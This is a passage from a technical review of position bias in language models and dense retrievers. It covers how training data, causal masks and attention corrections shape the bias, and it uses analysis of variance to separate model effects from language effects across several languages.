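The result does not depend entirely on recalling whole lists. A second task was closer to ordinary next-token prediction: the model saw a list of random symbols, then a short stretch of it followed by blanks, and had to fill in what came next. When the stretches came from anywhere in the list, or mostly from its end, accuracy was close to its maximum. When each trial included one stretch of each kind, accuracy again followed a clear U-shaped curve for the GPT-2 models and a much shallower one for Llama.

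#### Is the causal mask responsible for the left arm?

Salvatore and colleagues also trained a recurrent network and T5 on free recall. The recurrent network, which reads the list one item at a time and carries a running summary forward, recalled the early items almost perfectly and usually began with the first. T5, a transformer whose encoder has no causal mask, was about equally accurate at every position in the list and about equally likely to begin its recall at any of them.

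A recurrent network has no causal mask, so the mask cannot be the only possible cause of an early preference. Reading in order may be enough. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports the same preference in another family of sequential models, in an experiment designed to exclude biases inherited from people. A causal mask gives a transformer information about order even without a positional encoding, which the paper overlooks when it argues that attention ignores order and that the preference in transformers must therefore come from the data or the task. The T5 result is consistent with a role for the mask, but T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the mask's effect.

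To study attention sinks, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention in layers where at least one head gave the first token more than 80% of its attention on average. In free recall, accuracy fell most at the first item but also declined over the rest of the list. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape completely and performed worse throughout the list, while Llama performed worse only near the start. Performance on running span hardly changed. When they disrupted attention at other positions in GPT-2 Small, performance fell only for the items around that position.

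They conclude that attention sinks support recall across the whole list and help cause the preference for early items. But the ablation disrupted whole layers, which also removes whatever else those layers do. Performance on running span may have survived because the task is easier, with at most seven items to return. The comparison with other positions is better evidence that the first token has a special role.

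### Retraining finished models on skewed data

Researchers can apply the same method to models already trained on ordinary text, by training them briefly on data with the positions changed. This is a harder test of the data's effect, because the new data may have to reverse a preference the model already has.

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested how training data affects position bias in dense retrievers, programs that turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. They divided English Wikipedia articles into thirds and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that only one third could answer, which three other models then checked. They trained each of eight pretrained models four separate times, each time on about 41,000 questions, with answers only in the first third,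 only in the middle, only in the last, or equally in all three. The eight included models with and without a causal mask, and one without positional encoding.

The bias followed the training data in all eight models. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.672 for answers in the first 100 characters of a passage when it was trained on beginnings, and 0.415 when it was trained on endings. For answers after the 500th character, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Balanced training reduced the relative drop in score from the best position to the worst by 57% to 87%, compared with the most harmful skewed training for each model.

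Beginnings and endings also differ in content, so Yu and colleagues placed the same segment at the beginning, middle or end of its document. In the two models they tested this way, position accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation in scores after skewed training and at most 2% after balanced training.

The original model still affected position bias after training. GPT-2-medium continued to give its highest similarity scores to evidence at the end of a document, whichever of the three skewed sets it had trained on. Skewed data can also bias a model toward certain positions only if the model has information about position. When Yu and colleagues removed the position signal from BERT, an encoder without a causal mask, skewed training no longer made it prefer either end, although it could still retrieve documents. Similarly, *PERK* (2025) describes a method that gives a model documents as an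 unordered batch. Moving the relevant document to positions not used in training changed the method's results by only 1 to 2%.

Yu and colleagues tested the Qwen3-0.6B retrievers in Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian, although this further training had been only in English. In every language, the retrievers scored higher when the answer was in the position that the English data had favoured. On 66,639 questions written by Korean speakers, the score of the model trained on English beginnings fell from 0.639 for the earliest answers to 0.300 for the latest. With training on English endings, it rose from 0.351 to 0.604. A bias that a model shows in seven languages may therefore come from data in one of them, so consistency across languages does not establish that the architecture is responsible, although it is often read that way.

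### What ordinary training sets can teach about position

Search for a Wikipedia passage and the program returns a ranked list, with the most tempting wrong passages near the top. Many training sets inherit that order. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, worked out what a model should learn from it. Let r(j) be the probability that an ideal reader assigns to the passage in place j being the relevant one. Then

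log r(j) = log π(j) + log [F₁(xⱼ) / F₀ⱼ(xⱼ)] + c

π(j) is how often the relevant passage appears in place j in the training data. F₁(xⱼ) is the probability of seeing the text xⱼ if the passage is relevant, F₀ⱼ(xⱼ) is the probability of seeing it if the passage is a distractor in place j, and c is the same for every place.

Suppose half of the distractors in first place look like answers, but only a tenth of those in last place do. An answer-like passage is then five times stronger evidence in last place than in first, so an ideal reader learns to favor late passages even if the relevant passage is equally common in every position. If the relevant passage is placed at random and the distractors are shuffled, position carries no information about relevance and the reader should ignore it. Because the formula assumes an ideal reader and leaves out the architecture, it gives the direction of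 the bias that the data encourage, but not the position curve of an actual model.

Ma and colleagues tested those directions on Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, with twenty passages per question. Ranking the distractors instead of shuffling them moved the model's preference toward the end, and reversing the ranking moved it back toward the start. Putting the relevant passage only in places 11 to 20 produced the strongest preference for late positions. The following accuracies, in percent, come from 452 questions, with another model judging the answers. "Middle" is the average of the 5th, 10th and 15th places.

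| Further training of Vicuna-7B | First | Middle | Last | Start minus end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | −0.7 |
| Ranked distractors, dataset's answers | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | −14.2 |
| Shuffled distractors, dataset's answers | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | −3.1 |
| Shuffled distractors, model's own answers | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 | −15.5 |

The second and third rows differ only in the order of the distractors, which changed the start-minus-end difference by 11 points. In the last row, the model was trained to give the same answer it had given when it saw only the relevant passage. Ma and colleagues recommend this method, which raised accuracy at the worst position in all six models they tried, ranging in size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the position gap from 8.2 points to 4.0 with only 2,300 training questions. After training, the causal mask still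 gave early tokens the same extra attention, but the heads that find the relevant passage depended more on its content and less on its position.

Not every such method works as well. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) proposes training a model so that its predictions at weak positions match those it makes at strong ones. When Ma and colleagues applied a version of this to Vicuna-7B under their own training settings, the position gap fell only from 12.2 to 11.0 points.

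Training Vicuna-7B on shuffled data also did not flatten the curve. The dip in the middle disappeared, but when the training targets were the model's own answers, it came to strongly favor passages late in the prompt. Ma and colleagues trace this to the base model's loss of accuracy over distance. Longer prompts lowered the start-minus-end difference by 14 to 24 points per 1,000 tokens, at similar rates before and after training. Reducing the rotation RoPE applies between successive tokens flattened the curve. Their account explains a decline with distance, but not why training on the dataset's answers, with the same shuffled passages, left the model with almost no position preference.

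The effect of length could easily be mistaken for an effect of language. The shortest and longest thirds of the prompts differed by only about 420 tokens on average. At the measured rates, a translation that needs 420 more tokens could lower Vicuna's start-minus-end difference by 6 to 10 points, regardless of its grammar. This estimate extrapolates from English prompts and applies to one family of models. Qwen2.5 7B had no such tilt after the same training.

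### Where useful information lies in real text

Whether models learn the same things from real corpora as from lists and ranked passages depends on where the useful information in those corpora lies. The available measurements mostly record where answers to questions appear. According to *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021), answers in MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and web passages, tend strongly to appear early in the passage. *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection* (2020) found that choosing the first sentence or paragraph gave the right answer about 46% of the time in WikiQA and Natural Questions, two sets of questions about Wikipedia. The paper suggests that encyclopedia articles put general information first and that people tend to ask about general things.

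The skew depends on who writes the questions. For SQuAD, annotators read a paragraph and then wrote questions about it, and the 2021 analysis found the answers fairly evenly spread. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes them as concentrated near the beginning, with a long tail, but it measures position in characters from the start of the passage. Short passages have no late characters, so this measure leans early even if answers are evenly spread within each passage. *Where is the answer?* (2024) gives the same explanation for an early skew in Wikipedia articles about films, some of which have only one sentence.

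Yu and colleagues asked for questions about the beginning, middle and end of each article, but kept only those that clearly belonged to one part. Of the 481,236 questions that remained, 70% were about the beginning, 13% the middle and 17% the end. This resembles the two-ended data that gave Wu and colleagues their U-shape, though with a far larger share at the start. But the proportions depend heavily on the filter, and with the loosest version they were 46%, 26% and 28%.

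There is little evidence from other languages. *PosIR* (2026) reports the positions of relevant passages separately for English and Chinese documents and finds them broadly spread in both. But an automated pipeline generated the questions, and an even spread was desirable for a test of position bias, so the result is weak evidence of where Chinese writers put what readers want to know.

These figures also don't measure what a language model learns in its main training, where it predicts every next token. The useful information for a prediction may be the previous word, a name from the last paragraph or a definition from the first page, and none of these counts shows how often each distance matters. Salvatore and colleagues assume a particular mixture of recent and distant demands in their combined task, but no measurement yet shows that a real corpus contains it.

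*Dwell in the Beginning* (2024) tested how well a T5 model trained on web documents matched pieces of a document to the whole. The model favoured pieces from the beginning, even though the pieces used to train it for this task came evenly from all positions. The paper links this preference to the way web writers, especially journalists, tend to put the main points first. T5 had shown no early preference after training on random lists, so the contrast is consistent with an effect of real text, although the two tests also differ in many other ways.

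Results from models that generate text match the small experiments less closely. Among Wu and colleagues' networks, those with more layers had a stronger bias toward the start, but *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* found that the bias toward later positions grew from layer to layer in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first compares networks of different depth and the second compares layers within one model. The training task may still explain some of the difference, since next-token prediction rewards attention to recent words and a task with eight equally likely positions does not.

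### The missing comparison between languages

No published study seems to have trained identical models on different languages and measured their position bias. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on position bias dealt mainly with English. Yu and colleagues tested their English-trained retrievers in six other languages but left position-controlled training in those languages to future work.

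Such a study could train each model on translations of the same documents, in the same order, and repeat each training run from several random starting points. The models would then be tested on items with the same content in each language. If their accuracy curves differed more between languages than between repeated runs, the cause would have to be the language or how the tokenizer divides it. Repeating the test with prompts of equal length in tokens would help separate the two.

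Translated documents keep the layout of the originals, so this design would miss any difference in where writers of different languages put their main points. A second set of models, trained on texts originally written in each language, could reveal it. Training more models on the same texts with their sentences shuffled would show how much of any difference in position bias between the languages came from layout, because shuffling changes the order of the sentences but not the grammar within them.

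A third set of models, trained on English and Hindi in different proportions, could test how a language's share of the data affects position bias. Models the size of GPT-2 would be affordable, but they answer few questions correctly from long passages, so the tests would have to be simple, such as finding a name in a list of short sentences. The result might not hold for models a thousand times larger.

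## Changing attention inside trained models

Researchers can also change how a trained model's attention works while it answers, without retraining it. If accuracy then depends less on a passage's position, the part they changed was helping to produce the bias. The main experiments of this kind date from 2024 and used models with large position gaps. Newer models have less bias to correct. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noted that Qwen2.5 was already nearly perfect on retrieval tasks like theirs, which fits the small English gaps that Li and colleagues found in newer models.

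### A position signal in the tokens' vectors

Yu, Jiang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the task of matching random identifiers, with 50 pairs in the prompt. The model did worst when the requested pair was in the middle. In layers 15 to 20 of its 32 layers, the last token's attention focused on the requested pair, but less strongly when the pair was in the middle. Doubling the attention weights on a middle pair raised accuracy there, so weak attention was a cause of the errors.

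To find out what weakened attention to the requested pair, they changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the pair's tokens could attend only to each other and to the first token of the prompt. This masked the pair as if it were near the start. Attention to the pair rose in layers 15 to 20, even though their mask was unchanged, and accuracy improved wherever the pair was. Giving the pair the RoPE position of the last pair helped less. The mask in early layers therefore seems to add information about position to the tokens' vectors, which later layers use. But the changed mask also kept the other pairs' content out of the requested pair's vectors, and this alone could make the pair easier to find.

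The next experiment largely avoids that problem. The researchers averaged Mistral's vectors over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens, which cancels most of the effect of content. They then looked for channels (single numbers among the thousands in each vector) that rise or fall steadily along the string. One was channel 213. Its values shifted sharply when the researchers altered the mask for some of the tokens, but hardly at all when they altered those tokens' RoPE positions, so the signal comes mainly from the mask. When they subtracted 0.3 from this channel in the tokens of the 26th pair, in layers 15 to 20, the model attended more to that pair than to the first one. The same change to the 36th pair had the same effect, although the question was not about that pair.

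The correction multiplies one such channel by a constant, usually 0 or −1, in the middle layers, and only when calculating the last token's attention. An automatic search picks the channel and the constant in about ten minutes, using 100 identifier problems. With 140 pairs, the correction reduced Gemma-7B's position gap from 37.6 points to 3.8, mostly by raising accuracy in the middle, but it lowered Llama-2-13B's average accuracy from 71.0% to 53.9%. On questions with twenty documents, which are a better test because the search did not use them, average accuracy rose from 31.3% to 40.6% for Llama-2-7B and from 59.5% to 60.9% for Mistral-7B.

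In Vicuna-7B, setting the constant above 1 moved attention toward the start of the prompt, while negative values moved it toward the end. Being able to push the preference in either direction is stronger evidence of cause than a rise in accuracy. For Llama-2-7B, the correction increased running time from 14 to 15 minutes on 500 document prompts and from 22 to 32 minutes on 500 longer identifier prompts. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed in the models tested.

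### Subtracting the positional part of attention

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, corrected the attention weights themselves. They assumed that the attention a passage x receives in place k is a sum:

Attn(x, k) = rel(x) + bias(k) + noise

Here rel(x) is the passage's relevance to the question and bias(k) is the effect of its place. To measure the second term, they put the same dummy passage in every place in turn. Its relevance never changes, so any change in its attention comes from position. Subtracting gives

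Attn(x, k) − Attn(dummy, k) ≈ rel(x) − rel(dummy)

The last term is the same for every passage, so the result ranks passages by relevance regardless of position. When the answer was in the middle of twenty documents, Vicuna-7B's raw attention ranked the document containing it in the top three in 21% of cases, compared with 68% for the corrected attention. The model's attention therefore contained information about relevance, but the effect of position hid it.

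Hsieh and colleagues then rescaled the attention in the last 16 of 32 layers to follow the corrected scores. They tested two models on Natural Questions and on SynthWiki, a set of invented encyclopedia articles that a model cannot answer questions about from memory. The table gives accuracy in percent with twenty documents, before and after the correction. The last column is the position gap, calculated from the other three.

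| Model and test | First | 10th | Last | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 | 24.6 → 14.6 |
| Tulu-2-7B, Natural Questions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 | 21.6 → 18.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 | 16.6 → 17.6 |
| Tulu-2-7B, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 | 35.5 → 21.0 |

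Accuracy in the middle rose by 8 to 15 points in every row, but in one row accuracy in last place rose even more, so the gap grew slightly. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from concentrating attention on relevant documents, which helps in any position. The method also takes a lot of compute, because measuring the bias requires an extra pass through the model for every position.

A later experiment casts some doubt on the simple sum. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that moves the documents receiving the most attention to the end of the prompt and repeats this five times. If position adds a fixed amount to attention, or multiplies it by a fixed factor, correcting for it should make one round enough. The correction used a position curve estimated from the less-attended documents in each prompt.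 In a Llama-2 model with a strong bias towards late positions, one round gave 47.2% accuracy without the correction and 55.8% with it, while five rounds gave 70.7%. In a second Llama-2 model the correction changed nothing, but one round had already put the right document almost last. An automated research system ran these experiments and wrote the paper, and it tuned the correction on the test questions, which should have favoured the correction. But the position estimate is cruder than one from a dummy passage, so the estimate may be at fault rather than the sum.

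### Removing the order of the documents

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that makes the order of documents irrelevant. PINE lets all the documents attend to each other and keeps the causal mask only within each document. RoPE still requires a position for each document, so PINE assigns new ones. For each token, it calculates attention to the documents without RoPE, then places the highest-scoring documents closest to that token. If the token is inside a document, PINE always places that document last.

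None of these steps uses the original order. If the vectors entering a layer do not depend on the order, neither do the vectors leaving it. The first layer's input meets this condition, so by induction the model's output is the same for every order. The proof requires making the change in every layer and every head.

When Qwen1.5-110B judged pairs of answers, it picked the better one 87.2% of the time if that answer came first and 75.7% if it came second. With PINE, it did so 82.9% of the time in either order. Wang and colleagues also report large accuracy gains on pairs that test reasoning, such as 8.7 points for Llama-3-70B compared with a random order. That comparison probably overstates the gain, because a random order should score about halfway between the two fixed orders, but here it scored 78.9%, below both of them (87.8% and 80.3%). Measured from the halfway point, the gain is about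 3.5 points. With twenty documents, PINE scored 2 points below the model's ordinary average. PINE took about twice the normal running time for judging and eight times for twenty documents.

Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, tested PINE again on other models. Without PINE, Qwen1.5-7B scored 72.5% when the answer was in the first of twenty documents and 56.0% to 58.5% at the other positions tested. With PINE, it scored about 59% at every position tested. The gap between its best and worst positions fell from 16.5 points to 0.8, but mainly because accuracy dropped when the answer came first, and average accuracy fell by about a point. Llama-3.1-8B, which had a gap of only 3.8 points without PINE, improved at every position tested, but its MMLU average over different orders of the answer options fell from 65.5% to 63.6%.

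The retest also found that the guarantee can fail in practice. Computers store the attention scores with limited precision, and with thirty documents an average of only 17 scores were distinct. The original order can then determine how tied documents are arranged. RoToR, which Yoon and colleagues propose, avoids most ties by putting the documents in one fixed order, such as alphabetical, for all layers and heads. On the Qwen test, it scored about 63% at every position, and with thirty documents it took 43% less time than PINE.

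Wang and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the mask and RoPE. They blocked all attention between documents in Llama-3 models but kept RoPE. Accuracy fell most when the answer was near the start, and the remaining bias generally favoured the end. They conclude that the mask favours early documents and RoPE favours late ones, in line with the mathematical theory. But blocking this attention also stops the model from comparing documents as it reads them, so the drop in accuracy does not measure only the mask's positional effect.

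### How the preference changes with depth

The depth of the layers matters for these corrections. Yu, Jiang and colleagues changed the mask in early layers and saw the effect in later ones. *Attention Basin* (2025) likewise concludes that the bias forms early. In its experiments, accuracy was highest when the most important document was placed where attention in the shallowest layers was strongest. Choosing the position based on deeper layers worked less well.

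*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, from January 2026, seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. It measured positional influence in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B without altering them. The method, layer conductance, changes the input in small steps from all zeros to the real text and adds up how much each position's vector in a given layer contributes to the next-token prediction. The study slid a ten-word window along each of eight texts one word at a time, so that every word appeared once in each of the ten positions.

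In the early layers, the last two words had 30% to 40% of the influence, compared with the 20% they would have if all positions mattered equally. Their share grew with depth, and in the final layer the last word had nearly all the influence. The share of the first two words was highest in early layers, above 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, then fell and levelled off. With 50-word windows, the dip in the middle was deeper. The measurements take a lot of compute because each window needs a forward and a backward pass for every layer.

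This concentration is unavoidable in the final layer, because only the last token's vector determines the prediction. Some of the rise with depth therefore reflects information from the whole window collecting in the last token, rather than a growing preference for the content of recent words. On this reading, the measurements are compatible with a bias that forms early.

When the researchers shuffled the words of a text, each layer's profile stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.99. These profiles therefore do not depend on the prompt's grammar or meaning. As with the random identifiers, though, the models could still have learned the pattern from ordinary text.

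### From mechanism to origin

The interventions show that much of the position bias in these models acts through attention, but not why attention came to favour some positions. In Mistral, the causal mask produces the steady change in channel 213, but training set the query and key matrices that make a low value in that channel attract attention. Hsieh and colleagues leave the root cause open for similar reasons and list the training text, the architecture and the optimisation process as candidates.

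PINE provides the least evidence about where position bias comes from, because ignoring the order of the documents would remove a preference for any document position, whatever its cause. For example, if a model used Hindi passages poorly when they came late in the input because it had trained on few long Hindi texts, PINE would remove that bias too.

Ma and colleagues reduced position gaps by retraining, with the causal mask still in place. Disrupting attention sinks removed a U-shape that Salvatore and colleagues had produced through training. The architecture can supply a position signal while the training data determine how the model uses it, so changing either may reduce the bias.

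### Languages tested

The evidence for these corrections in chat models is almost entirely in English. Hsieh and colleagues used English Wikipedia and invented English articles. Wang, Yoon and Tang and their colleagues also relied on English question sets, apart from tasks such as generating molecules. Yu, Jiang and colleagues also used random identifiers and LongBench, a bilingual collection of long tasks, but reported the LongBench results by task type, not by language or position. None of them tested whether a correction chosen in one language reduces position bias in another.

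PINE's proof does not depend on language, so the method should remain unaffected by order in other languages, though it might be less accurate. The other corrections are less certain to transfer. For example, channel 213 tracks position in tokens, and token counts differ between languages.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, applied a correction to mGTE in English, Chinese, German, Italian, Korean and Hindi. mGTE is an encoder that turns a whole document into one vector for search, and it tends to give the opening too much weight. Their method divides the document into blocks of 128 tokens and makes the token that summarises the document give each block equal attention. This improved how well the vector represented later parts of documents, but it requires a second pass through the model. Because mGTE has no causal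 mask and does not write answers, this is only indirect evidence about chat models.

The cross-language evidence is clearer for corrections made through training. Retrievers trained on balanced English data scored 0.13 to 0.26 on Yu, Han and Park's position-sensitivity index across the seven test languages, while those trained on skewed English data scored 0.33 to 0.64. To test attention in a similar way, researchers could choose a correction using English prompts and apply it unchanged to the same passages in Hindi. If it removed the bias in both languages, the bias would probably depend on the same mechanism in both, whatever its origin.

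## How much of the difference is model and how much is language

In a crossed design, every model answers questions in every language. Researchers can then compare the models' averages over the same languages, and the languages' averages over the same models. If a study tested Llama only in English and Qwen only in Hindi, any difference between the results could come from the model or the language.

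Menschikov and colleagues used a crossed design. The first version of their paper covered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in five languages, and a later version added three more models. They used three kinds of prompt: one with correct relevance labels on the passages, one that labelled every passage irrelevant, and one without labels. Averaged over the three, the start-minus-end differences in percentage points are:

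| Model | English | Russian | German | Hindi | Vietnamese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.9 | +4.4 | +10.6 | +13.1 | +10.9 | +8.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.0 | −0.9 | −2.1 | −4.3 | +0.4 | −1.58 |
| Mean | +1.95 | +1.75 | +4.25 | +4.40 | +5.65 | +3.60 |

Llama favors early positions in every language. Qwen favors late positions in four languages and has almost no preference in Vietnamese. The direction of the bias therefore depends mostly on the model, but its size seems to depend on the language too, since Llama's preference is more than twice as large in Hindi as in English.

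### Splitting the variation

Menschikov and colleagues conclude that position bias comes mainly from the model. They do not put a number on this, but one can calculate it from the table with analysis of variance, a standard method for dividing variation among its sources. It treats each difference as a sum:

difference = overall mean + model effect + language effect + remainder

The model effect is the model's mean minus the overall mean, which is +5.18 for Llama and −5.18 for Qwen. The language effect is calculated the same way, and for Hindi it is 4.40 − 3.60 = +0.80. Adding both effects to the overall mean gives Llama an expected difference of 3.60 + 5.18 + 0.80 = 9.58 in Hindi. The actual difference is 13.1, which leaves about 3.5 that the two effects don't explain.

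Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, use the same subtraction to measure how far a judge model's scores in one language differ from what the model's average and the language's average would predict. They warn that the remainder can also include real differences in how well a model handles particular tasks in particular languages. In the position data, the remainder includes both chance variation and the interaction between model and language, because there is only one number for each combination of the two.

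Squaring each effect and adding over all ten combinations gives the sums of squares:

| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 × 5.18² ≈ 268.3 | 79% |
| Language | 2 × (1.65² + 1.85² + 0.65² + 0.80² + 2.05²) ≈ 22.8 | 7% |
| Interaction and chance | 341.4 − 268.3 − 22.8 ≈ 50.3 | 15% |

The prompts without labels are closest to ordinary use, and for them the shares are about 73%, 12% and 14%.

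With 2,000 questions per language, each start-minus-end difference has a standard error of at most about 1.6 points. On average, chance would add at most 2.5 to the sum of squares for the model and at most 10 to each of those for language and the interaction. Chance therefore cannot explain the model's share. It probably explains only a small part of the interaction's share, but it could explain nearly half of the language's share.

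Position preference also depends on how the prompt labels the passages. Llama's early preference averages 6.0 points without labels and 3.7 with correct ones, but 16.7 when the prompt labels every passage irrelevant, including the one with the answer. Nearly two-thirds of its overall average therefore comes from the misleading prompt. Qwen's late preference averages only half a point without labels, so in ordinary prompts the models differ mostly because Llama has an early preference and Qwen has hardly any preference.

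### Does Hindi strengthen the bias?

Llama's preference is stronger in Hindi than in English, but this may have little to do with language. The English questions came from SQuAD2.0 and the Russian ones from a similar Russian dataset, while the German, Hindi and Vietnamese questions came from MLQA, a multilingual Wikipedia-based dataset. Llama's differences are smaller for the first two languages (4.4 and 4.9 points) than for the three from MLQA (10.6 to 13.1 points).

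Using only the MLQA languages in the calculation raises the model's share to 95% and lowers the language's to 1%, leaving 4% for interaction and chance. Most of the apparent influence of language therefore comes from how English and Russian differ from the other three languages. That difference could reflect the larger amount of English and Russian text in the training data, but it could equally reflect the datasets.

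The datasets also differ in difficulty. Across all models and prompts in the later version, average accuracy was 90% in English and 87% in Russian, compared with 63% in German and 47% in both Hindi and Vietnamese. The English and Russian tests therefore left much less room for a gap.

One way to allow for this is to compare odds instead of percentages. In Hindi without labels, Llama's accuracy is 72.9% with the relevant passage first, or odds of 72.9/27.1 ≈ 2.69, and 64.4% with the passage last, or odds of 64.4/35.6 ≈ 1.81. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these odds is about 0.40. A log-odds shift of this size changes accuracy by about 10 points when accuracy is near 50%, but by only 2 points near 95%.

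The corresponding figure for Llama is 0.38 in English, 0.40 in Russian, 0.34 in German and 0.38 in Vietnamese. In every language, putting the passage first instead of last made the odds of a correct answer about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high. On this scale, Llama's bias is almost the same in Hindi as in English, at least in prompts without labels. The difference in percentage points still matters to someone who needs correct answers in Hindi, but it is poor evidence that Hindi makes Llama more sensitive to position.

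The distractors are also a problem. Menschikov and colleagues chose them at random from the dataset, so most were easy to rule out. Liu and colleagues found that random distractors raise accuracy at every position, which makes a ceiling effect more likely. How hard the distractors are to rule out may also vary by language, because a model that reads Hindi poorly could be worse at recognizing that a Hindi passage is irrelevant.

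### What averaging hides

Llama favored the start 8.2 points more in Hindi than in English, and Qwen favored the end 3.3 points more. Both models have their largest bias in Hindi, but because the shifts go in opposite directions, they partly cancel in the Hindi average, which is close to the German average and below the Vietnamese one. Analysis of variance therefore attributes most of this change to the interaction between model and language.

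Repeating the calculation on the size of each difference, regardless of sign, gives 64% for the model, 26% for the language and 10% for interaction and chance. Language seems to matter more for the strength of the bias than for its direction, although the datasets and the ceiling also affect this result. Chance also makes small biases look larger when the signs are ignored.

Cancellation also weakens a result from the five-model version, in which Menschikov and colleagues found no significant differences between languages after averaging over the models. Without labels, DeepSeek 7B Chat had a late preference of 6.0 points, and Llama had an early preference of the same size. If a language strengthened both preferences equally, the average would not change.

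In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. They did not vary position, but they found a similar cancellation in ordinary accuracy. On reasoning tasks, the number of tokens per word had no clear effect on average across the models, but the effect differed from model to model, and those differences accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. A further 7% to 9% depended on the pairing of model and language, even after they had allowed for script, language family, tokenization and other measured features.

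A missing result can also distort the averages. Menschikov and colleagues left out DeepSeek's Hindi results because it did so poorly in that language, so the Hindi average is the only one that doesn't include DeepSeek's strong late preference. Without labels, the Hindi average over the other four models is +1.9 points, the highest of the five languages. If DeepSeek had shown its usual late preference in Hindi, the average would have been about +0.3.

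### Two models cannot stand for all models

The 79% figure applies to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that researchers may treat models as fixed if they care only about the ones they tested, but must treat them as a sample to draw conclusions about models in general. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. That suits a developer choosing between two products, but where position bias comes from is a question about models in general.

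A small sample of models gives a very uncertain estimate of how much of the difference comes from the model. In Kishore's example, which uses simulated ratings from three models, the estimated variance between models is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. With only two models, the usual interval for a variance runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it.

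The result also depends on which two models the researchers pick. Without labels, the average start-minus-end differences of Llama and Qwen are 6.5 points apart, but those of Qwen and Mistral 7B are only 0.8 points apart.

Even eight models can be too few for a stable estimate. Li and colleagues tested eight models in four languages with twenty documents. The same calculation on their position gaps gives 60% for the model, 9% for the language and 31% for interaction and chance. Without the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the shares are 20%, 21% and 60%, so most of the apparent dominance of the model share comes from one weak model. However, position gaps do not show the direction of the bias, and with 500 questions per language, many of them are small enough to be due to chance. On multiple-choice questions, the shares are 32%, 16% and 53%.

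The model share combines the effects of architecture, vocabulary, training text and training method, so a large share would not identify the architecture as the cause. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 both use RoPE and the same memory-saving form of attention. According to Menschikov and colleagues, they differ in vocabulary and training text, with about 15 trillion tokens for Llama and 18 trillion for Qwen. Llama's developers also used a mask that stopped the model from attending from one document to another within a long sequence.

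Yu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B that differed only in where the answers appeared in the training data. An analysis of variance that treated each copy as a separate model would count differences caused entirely by the data as model effects.

### A design that separates model from language

A better test would start with parallel items, with the same questions, passages and answers in every language. MLQA contains about 12,000 English questions, so Menschikov and colleagues could have taken their English test from the same source as their German, Hindi and Vietnamese ones, as Li and colleagues did. Parallel items would keep differences between datasets from being mistaken for differences between languages, although a translation may still be harder to understand than the original.

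The next step is to control the length of the prompts in tokens, which seems to have varied a lot, judging by the running times that Menschikov and colleagues report. Without labels, Qwen took 99 minutes on the Hindi test and 14 on the English one, while Llama took 67 and 15. Longer answers could explain part of this, but the Hindi text probably also broke into many more tokens, especially for Qwen.

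Researchers could run the test once with the same passages in every language, and once with distractor text added or removed until the token counts match. They would have to match the counts separately for each model, because tokenizers differ. Matching would remove any language effect caused by the number of tokens, so an effect that remained would need another explanation, such as word order or a lack of training text.

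The distractors should be hard enough to keep accuracy well below 100% even in English. A search program could select passages that resemble the question but do not contain the answer, and the researchers could translate the same passages into every language. They should shuffle the distractors, because Ma and colleagues showed that a ranked order carries information about which passage is relevant.

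Menschikov and colleagues tested the first, middle and last of five places, and the start-minus-end difference leaves out the middle. To see more of the curve, researchers could use twenty passages, put the relevant one in five or more places, and ask every question at each of them. They could then see whether a language moves the preference toward one end or deepens the dip in the middle.

They should also vary the wording of the prompt, given how much the labels changed Llama's preference. In Kishore's simulated example, the reliability of a score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 with one model, one wording and one run. Repeating the run five times raised it only to 0.78, while using four wordings raised it to 0.84 and using three models raised it to 0.87.

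#### Paired statistics

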